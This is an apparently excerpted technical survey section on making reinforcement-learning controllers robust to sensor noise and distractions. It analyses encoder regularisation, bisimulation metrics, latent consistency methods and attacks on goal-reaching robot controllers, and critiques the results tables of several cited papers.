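Write the policy's average action as μ(s) = h(φ(s)), where φ is the encoder and h, the head, is the rest of the network. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the encoder has constant K_φ and the head has constant K_h, then for any reading y within ε of the true state s,

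$$\|\mu(y)-\mu(s)\|\;\le\;K_h\,\|\varphi(y)-\varphi(s)\|\;\le\;K_hK_\varphi\,\varepsilon$$

A spectral constraint limits K_φ by capping each layer's norm, the largest singular value of its weight matrix. If the activation functions don't increase distances, K_φ is at most the product of these norms. This bound holds for every input but can be very loose. A Jacobian penalty instead adds ‖J_φ(s)‖² to the training loss, where J_φ(s) is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's outputs with respect to its inputs at a visited state s. For small random errors with variance σ² in every direction, the representation moves by an average squared distance of about σ²‖J_φ(s)‖². The penalty acts on the encoder's actual local slope, but it does not guarantee a small slope away from the training states.

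Neither method limits the change in action by itself, because the head can undo its effect. If training divides the encoder's outputs by ten and multiplies the head's first weights by ten, K_φ falls by a factor of ten but the policy stays the same. A layer that rescales each representation to a fixed length can similarly undo a spectral cap by scaling short vectors back up. The limit therefore also has to cover the head and any rescaling.

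If the head is limited, a penalty on the encoder also reduces the policy's sensitivity, but it is stricter than a penalty on the actions. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with covariance Σ, a small reading error δ changes the action distribution by a KL divergence of about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}J_\varphi^{\top}\,M\,J_\varphi\,\delta,\qquad M=J_h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}J_h$$

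A sensitivity penalty reduces this quantity. A Jacobian penalty on the encoder replaces M with the identity matrix, so the two penalties are equivalent, up to a constant, only if the head is equally sensitive to every direction in the representation. If a head turns 256 numbers into a steering command and a throttle command, small changes along at least 254 directions have no effect on its output, but the encoder penalty still penalises them.

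A uniform limit also lowers nominal return where the best action changes sharply. For the vehicle that should switch between full left and full right at the centre line, limiting K_hK_φ to K per metre reduces nominal return by at least 1/(3K), the same reduction as from a sensitivity penalty that makes the steering equally gradual. Moving the limit into the encoder does not make this loss smaller if the limit treats all differences between readings alike.

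### What an encoder can safely discard

Regularising the representation could help because an encoder can respond to some differences between observations and not to others. Suppose the vehicle steers by camera, and the image shows the lane markings and some billboards. If the encoder outputs only the position in the lane, its output stays the same however much the billboards change, and the head can still switch sharply at the centre line. No single limit on the Lipschitz constant could achieve this, because a new billboard changes far more pixels than a small shift in the markings.

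*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) models this situation as an exogenous block MDP. The hidden state has a relevant part s and an irrelevant part ξ, such as the billboards. ξ changes on its own and affects neither the reward nor s. Each observation x can come from only one hidden state, so an ideal encoder φ* recovers s exactly from x. A policy that acts optimally on φ*(x) earns the optimal nominal return J* whatever the billboards show, so it has no nominal loss and no robustness gap.

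The assumption that each observation has only one possible source excludes ordinary sensor error. If a position sensor can be wrong by 10 centimetres, a vehicle at the centre and one 20 centimetres to the right can both produce a reading of 10 centimetres right of centre, so no encoder can recover the exact position from that reading.

*Learning Robust Representations with Long-Term Information for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ROUSER, a method that relies on the same assumption. ROUSER trains a representation of each observation and action to carry as much information as possible about the action's long-term value and as little as possible about anything else in the observation. It beat earlier methods on eleven of twelve tasks with unseen backgrounds or colours, the kind of disturbance the assumption allows.

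An encoder can also discard too much. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) trains an encoder to give similar representations to a video and to a copy with random patches missing. The paper proves that removing variables does no harm if they affect neither the rewards nor the relevant dynamics, but random patches can also remove variables that do. On a task where a cart has to swing up and balance a pole, the method did slightly worse than two competitors, perhaps because the patches sometimes hid the thin pole.

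### Why no encoder can separate confusable states

Regularising the representation cannot avoid the trade-off in the one-step task with states A and B. The matching action earns 10, the action for the other state earns −10 and the safe action earns 4. If an encoder gives A and B the same representation, the head has to act the same way in both. Either risky action then averages 0, so the best nominal return is 4, from the safe action. If the encoder keeps A and B apart, the head can earn 10 on clean readings, but it then earns −10 when an adversary swaps them. The encoder cannot detect the swap, because a false reading of A is identical to a true one.

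Moving the two representations closer together doesn't avoid the trade-off either. Suppose the distance between them and the limit on the head together restrict the total variation distance between the action distributions for A and B to at most τ. The policy with the highest nominal return then acts on the reading with probability τ and takes the safe action otherwise. Changing τ only moves the policy along the existing frontier between nominal and worst-case return.

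This holds for any task, because an encoder followed by a head is still a policy that acts on one reading, so it can't do better than the best such policy. Such a policy can avoid both a nominal loss and a robustness gap only if, for every reading, some action is optimal in all the visited states that could produce it. If the shared action is only nearly optimal, as when the safe action earns 9.9, merging the states reduces reward only slightly. A filter or recurrent policy can do better because it also uses earlier readings.

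The best encoder also depends on the noise. Merging A and B is right when the sensor swaps them 40% of the time but wrong when it swaps them 20% of the time, so an encoder trained without information about the sensor can't suit both cases.

Regularisation can still raise the noisy return without lowering the nominal return if standard training left the policy short of the frontier, for example because the network reacts to irrelevant details.

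### Bisimulation metrics

To decide which states to merge, an algorithm needs a measure of how much the difference between them matters. Bisimulation metrics provide one. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to next states that are themselves close. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, give the version for a fixed policy π:

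$$d_\pi(s_i,s_j)=|r_i^{\pi}-r_j^{\pi}|+\gamma\,W(d_\pi)\big(P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s_i),P^{\pi}(\cdot\mid s_j)\big)$$

Here r_i^π is the expected reward in state s_i, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. If each of two states always leads back to itself and their rewards differ by 0.2 at every step, with γ = 0.9 the equation gives d = 0.2 + 0.9d, so d = 2. Two camera images with the same lane position but different billboards have distance 0 if the policy ignores the billboards.

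The distance limits the difference in value:

$$|V^{\pi}(s_i)-V^{\pi}(s_j)|\le d_\pi(s_i,s_j)$$

The reward term accounts for the difference in the current step, and the Wasserstein term accounts for later differences by pairing up the next states. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong use this to bound the error from merging states. If any two merged states are at most 2ε apart, the value function of the simplified task differs from the true one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the error is at most 2, where values can range from 0 to 100.

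Their bound also covers metrics that weight the next states by c < γ, but it then has an extra term, 2(γ − c)/((1 − γ)(1 − c)). For γ = 0.99 and c = 0.9, this term is 180, which is more than the largest possible value. They still found that smaller weights could work surprisingly well in practice.

Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC) trains an encoder to reproduce the metric. For pairs of recorded states, it minimises the squared difference between the distance separating their representations and the right-hand side of the recursive equation, which it estimates with a learned model of the next representations. If the match were perfect, the earlier limit on the change of action would become K_h d_π(s, y). The effect of a reading error on the action would then be limited by how much the error changed the policy's expected rewards, not by its size in centimetres or pixels.

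### When the metric merges the wrong states

The metric can also be zero for states that need different actions. A policy that always takes the matching action earns 10 in either A or B, and the task then ends, so d_π(A, B) = 0. An encoder that follows the metric merges the two states, and the best possible return drops from 10 to 4. The value bound still holds, since both states are worth 10 under the original policy, but no head can carry out that policy once the states are merged.

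The original bisimulation metric avoids this by comparing the two states under the same action and taking the largest difference over all actions. It therefore separates A and B, because the same action earns 10 in one and −10 in the other. However, the maximum is hard to compute when there are many actions, and it can separate states because of actions that no sensible policy would take.

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) describes a similar failure with random policies. In one state, the policy chooses two actions equally often, one earning 0 and the other earning 1. In another state, it does the same, but a different action earns the 1. Both states have an average reward of 0.5, so the usual metric gives them a distance of 0 even though their policies differ. The paper replaces the difference between average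 rewards with the average difference between rewards, which is 0.5 here.

But the same calculation also gives 0.5 when it compares the first state with itself, drawing the two actions independently, so the new reward term doesn't distinguish the two states any better than it distinguishes a state from its own copy. In the A and B example, the term is still zero, because the matching policy always earns 10. The method also measures distances between pairs of states and actions, which may help more. Taking A's best action in both A and B gives rewards that differ by 20, so if the training data include both cases, training encourages the encoder to keep the states separate.

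They tested the revised metric inside DrQ-v2, an algorithm that learns from images. They used it to replace the metric in two existing methods, MICo and SimSR, on nine control tasks and three robot manipulation tasks, and the revised versions generally learned better policies. On the nine control tasks, they compared the revised and original metrics using three training runs per method in the default setting, which adds no distractions or sensor noise. The improvement is therefore in nominal return and doesn't show how the policies would perform with a noisy sensor.

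### Collapsed representations

Training can merge all states, not just two. If the agent gets no reward until it first solves the task, all rewards in the early data are zero, and the recursive equation reduces to d = γW(d). Its only solution is a distance of zero between all states. An encoder that follows this metric maps every state to the same point, so the controller becomes a constant policy. This policy has no robustness gap but earns little return.

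Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong call this embedding collapse. They also identify the opposite failure, in which representations grow without limit because the learned model predicts points outside the range that real states occupy. To prevent this, they cap the length of the representation, using the fact that true distances can't exceed the range of the rewards divided by 1 − γ.

To prevent collapse, they add a reward for reaching situations that the model predicts badly, which encourages the agent to explore. They also train a second network to predict the agent's action from two consecutive representations. It can't do this if all representations are the same, so the encoder has to keep information about whatever the agent can control.

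Even without collapse, the metric may not remove distractions. Luo and colleagues point out that the metric for a fixed policy is guaranteed to ignore irrelevant features only if the policy already ignores them. If a vehicle brakes for billboards, its rewards depend on what the billboards show, so the metric still distinguishes states by their billboards. In practice, the algorithms also use imperfect models of the next state and rewards collected by older policies.

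### Latent consistency and contrastive training

Another way to find the relevant information is to train the encoder so that a model can predict the next representation from the current one and the action. This is called self-prediction, or latent consistency. An encoder that maps every observation to the same representation would make this prediction perfect, so the encoder also needs a signal from the rewards or the value function. DeepMDP, for example, also predicts the reward.

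Park, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, use consistency to make a controller ignore changes in appearance. VIGOR builds on TD-MPC2, an algorithm that plans ahead with a learned model of its representations. Half of the training images get only a small random shift, while the other half also get an unrelated picture blended over them. VIGOR then requires the model to predict the same next representations from a heavily altered image as from a lightly altered one:

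$$\big\|\,m(z_t,a_t)-z^{\text{light}}_{t+1}\,\big\|^2$$

Here m is the model, z_t is the representation of either kind of image, and the target comes from a lightly altered image of the next step. The update treats the target as fixed, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by moving the target instead of improving the prediction. A second loss keeps the representations of the two versions of each image close.

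Contrastive methods also bring the representations of two versions of the same image together, but they push those of different images apart, which prevents collapse. However, the contrastive loss doesn't take into account which action each image requires, so it can separate images that may need to stay close because they call for the same action. When Park and colleagues replaced VIGOR's second loss with a contrastive one, the agent learned more slowly and coped less well with new backgrounds.

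### Tests with irrelevant distractions

A method that works against distractions may not work against sensor noise. An encoder may remove billboards perfectly and still pass on a 10-centimetre error in position, and one that smooths out small position errors may fail when the background changes. Similarly, a policy that withstands random noise may not withstand an adversary, as the ordinary policy for Hopper showed.

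Park and colleagues trained agents on clean images and tested them with seven kinds of visual change, such as new backgrounds and lighting. The table gives average returns under these changes. DreamerV3 is another algorithm that learns a model of its environment.

| Learner | Control tasks, without VIGOR | Control tasks, with VIGOR | Manipulation tasks, without VIGOR | Manipulation tasks, with VIGOR |
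|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 778 | 40 | 132 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 768 | 64 | 98 |

The altered images alone don't explain the gain. On two tasks, agents trained on the same mixture of images without the two consistency losses scored 627, compared with 823 for the complete method. Agents that saw only heavily altered images scored 399, apparently because the strong alterations made the task too hard to learn. That would be a failure of training rather than a conflict between performance on clean and disturbed images.

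On clean images, VIGOR and TD-MPC2 learned at similar speeds, so there was no obvious loss of nominal performance. Unfamiliar camera rotations remained difficult. The comparison covered seven kinds of change, all of which leave the relevant information visible. It didn't include errors in state readings or attacks designed to cause the most damage.

HRSSM, a method by Sun and colleagues, trains on images with missing patches and uses a bisimulation metric. It matched or beat DreamerV3 on clean backgrounds and outperformed most other methods on video backgrounds. Park and colleagues later found that HRSSM scored higher than DreamerV3 on the control tasks (663 to 635) but lower on the manipulation tasks (45 to 64). The benefit of its encoder therefore depended on the task and on how the tests changed the images.

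Luo and colleagues ran the broadest test of bisimulation-type methods. They compared five of them with DeepMDP and with SAC, which has no extra loss on the encoder. The benchmark has 20 tasks where the agent receives numerical readings and 14 where it receives images, making 370 combinations of task and noise.

In the numerical tasks, "Gaussian noise" means extra random numbers appended to the exact state. A vehicle would receive its true position together with, say, 32 irrelevant numbers. In a harder version, a fixed matrix mixes all the numbers, but the state can still be recovered exactly. In the image tasks, random pixels fill the background and the robot stays visible. All of this noise distracts from the state without corrupting it, so the results don't show how the methods handle a wrong position reading.

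SimSR performed best on most numerical tasks, and RAP, another metric method, performed best on most image tasks. But SAC and DeepMDP were competitive, and DBC was the weakest method. SAC performed almost as well with greyscale video backgrounds, the usual test in earlier work, as with clean backgrounds, so good results on that test are weak evidence that a metric loss is useful.

The next table averages returns over six numerical tasks with distractions. LayerNorm rescales the numbers in each representation to a standard mean and spread.

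| Method | Metric loss | Without LayerNorm | With LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC with capped length | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

LayerNorm more than doubled DeepMDP's return, raising it to the same level as SimSR's. SimSR already rescales its representations to a fixed length and uses self-prediction, and it did much worse in Luo and colleagues' tests when they removed self-prediction. SimSR's advantage may therefore have little to do with the metric.

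They checked this by measuring the representations directly. Let D₊ be the average distance between representations of the same relevant state with different distractions, and D₋ the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations. The denoising factor is

$$\frac{D_--D_+}{D_-+D_+}$$

If changing the distraction moves the representation by 1 on average and randomly chosen observations are 3 apart, the factor is 0.5. A perfect encoder scores 1. To isolate the metric's effect, additional encoders were trained on data collected by the same kind of SAC agent. Those trained only with a metric loss removed some of the distraction, but generally less than those trained by self-prediction. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction usually did not improve the result further.

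In their main comparison, Luo and colleagues trained and tested agents with the same type of distraction. They also tested agents on images or videos not used in training, and SAC and DeepMDP again remained competitive. Neither experiment measures how much clean return an agent loses by training with distractions, and the study includes no attacks.

### Random sensor noise and hidden-state steering

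In *Diffeomorphic Hidden-State Steering* (DHS), Lee (2026) tests controllers on readings with real errors. The controllers learned by imitating expert demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so the results are success rates instead of returns. DHS corrects the trained network's hidden state, an internal vector, while the robot runs, without changing the network.

DHS first runs the demonstrations through the network and records the hidden states. On a task called Square, 29 of 512 directions accounted for 90% of the variation among them. These directions differed between groups of hidden states, so DHS learns a curved, reversible coordinate system in place of fixed axes. During operation, it shrinks each coordinate z_i according to its variance a_i in the demonstrations:

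$$z_i^{+}=\frac{a_i}{a_i+\beta}\,z_i$$

With β = 0.3, a coordinate with variance 10 keeps 97% of its value and one with variance 0.01 keeps 3%. If a coordinate that hardly varies in the demonstrations takes a large value, that value is probably mostly noise.

If the coordinates are normally distributed and each has independent noise with variance β, this is the best estimate of the clean value. The controller that multiplied noisy position readings by 0.8 used the same rule, and DHS has the same weakness because it also shrinks accurate readings.

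The table gives success rates on clean observations and on observations with Gaussian noise, in that order. Action smoothing is a simple alternative that averages the network's recent action predictions, giving more weight to the latest ones.

| Method | Square | Transport | Can | Coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged network | 79.0% / 39.7% | 45.0% / 37.3% | 90.7% / 55.3% | 72.0% / 67.0% |
| DHS | 78.7% / 51.7% | 36.0% / 41.0% | 93.7% / 61.7% | 77.3% / 73.0% |
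| Action smoothing | 78.0% / 57.7% | 60.7% / 56.3% | 93.3% / 57.3% | 73.7% / 61.3% |
| DHS and smoothing | 82.0% / 61.7% | 63.3% / 62.0% | 92.0% / 58.0% | 69.7% / 59.7% |

DHS raised the success rate under noise on all four tasks. On Square, Can and Coffee, the success rate on clean observations rose or barely fell, though some of the differences are close to the variation between test runs. On Transport, DHS lost 9 percentage points on clean observations and gained only 3.7 under noise. Lee chose β separately for each task and used the same value with and without noise.

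Action smoothing did better than DHS under noise on Square and Transport, and it raised the clean success rate on Transport from 45.0% to 60.7%. The original controller must therefore have been far from optimal on Transport. A claim that DHS avoids the trade-off needs a comparison with the smoothed controller as well as the original.

Another experiment shows why correcting unusual hidden states can recover only part of the loss. On Square, Lee applied the disturbance caused by sensor noise either to the 29 high-variance coordinates or to all the others. Disturbing the high-variance coordinates at every step reduced the success rate to 47.7%, while disturbing the others at every step left it at 74.7%. Most of the damage therefore came through coordinates that the network needs to distinguish real situations. DHS barely shrinks these coordinates, and shrinking them more would also remove useful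 information. Similarly, an encoder can't remove a false reading of A without losing the ability to recognise a true one.

The networks in these tests receive the last ten observations, so they can use earlier readings to correct the latest one. Lee tested only random noise, and an attacker could target the high-variance coordinates.

### Attacks on goal-reaching controllers

In *ReRoGCRL*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) test representation methods by running the same controllers with clean readings, with random noise and under attack. The tasks are goal-conditioned, meaning the agent receives a target along with the state. A simulated robot arm must reach a point or move an object there. The reward is 1 when the arm or object is close enough to the goal and 0 otherwise.

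With rewards of this kind, the reward difference in a bisimulation metric carries little information, because both states in most pairs have a reward of 0. Yin and colleagues replace this difference with a sensitivity-aware regulariser (SAR). For two inputs, SAR measures how far a small disturbance moves each representation, divides by the size of the disturbance, and takes the difference between the two ratios. These ratios are local estimates of the encoder's Lipschitz constant, but comparing them doesn't make them small. SAR is zero for an encoder that stretches every disturbance by a factor of 5, just as it is for one that doesn't react to disturbances at all.

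For learners without a metric, Yin and colleagues propose training on attacked observations as well as clean ones. Their attack needs only the policy network. It searches for a disturbance that moves the representation towards that of a very different input, made by reversing the sign of the state, the goal or both.

The table compares DDPG and GoFar, a newer method for goal-reaching tasks, with and without SimSR. Each entry gives the clean return, the return under uniform random noise and the lowest return under four attacks, averaged over five training runs.

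| Task | DDPG | DDPG with SimSR | GoFar | GoFar with SimSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 14.8 / 16.7 / 7.8 | 16.8 / 16.0 / 15.7 | 21.0 / 19.9 / 15.7 | 17.4 / 16.7 / 13.8 |
| Push | 12.8 / 13.6 / 5.4 | 12.6 / 15.4 / 10.5 | 18.4 / 16.1 / 8.2 | 14.2 / 13.1 / 12.4 |
| Reach | 29.9 / 28.9 / 1.9 | 29.9 / 29.5 / 26.8 | 27.8 / 27.6 / 11.2 | 27.9 / 27.9 / 28.0 |
| Slide | 0.6 / 1.9 / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.8 / 0.4 | 2.6 / 1.2 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 1.8 / 0.6 |

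With DDPG, SimSR greatly improved the return under attack on the first three tasks and barely lowered the return on clean readings. With GoFar, it lowered the clean return by 17% on Pick, 23% on Push and 35% on Slide. It also lowered GoFar's return under random noise on Pick and Push, so an engineer with an ordinary noisy sensor would do better to leave SimSR out. On Pick, it lowered the worst return under attack as well. The clean returns varied so much between runs that the exact size of their decline is uncertain.

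On Reach, by contrast, SimSR protected both learners without reducing their clean return. The arm only has to move to a point, and under these attacks it could apparently do so without reacting strongly to small errors in the readings.

The attacks were fairly weak. DDPG's return on Pick rose from 14.8 on clean readings to 19.9 under one attack that was supposed to lower it. That attack relies on the learned value function, which is often inaccurate when rewards are rare. The four attacks also optimise the disturbance at each step separately. Yin and colleagues did not train an adversary to plan over a whole episode, as ATLA does, so the true worst-case returns may be much lower than those reported.

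The SAR results are poor evidence that SAR protects the controller, even though they show almost no robustness gap. In seven of the eight combinations of learner and task, the return under both versions of the SAR paper's own attack equals the clean return to two decimal places, whereas even a weak attack normally changes the return a little. In six of the eight, the clean return with SAR also equals the clean return without it, but separately trained networks would rarely agree so closely.
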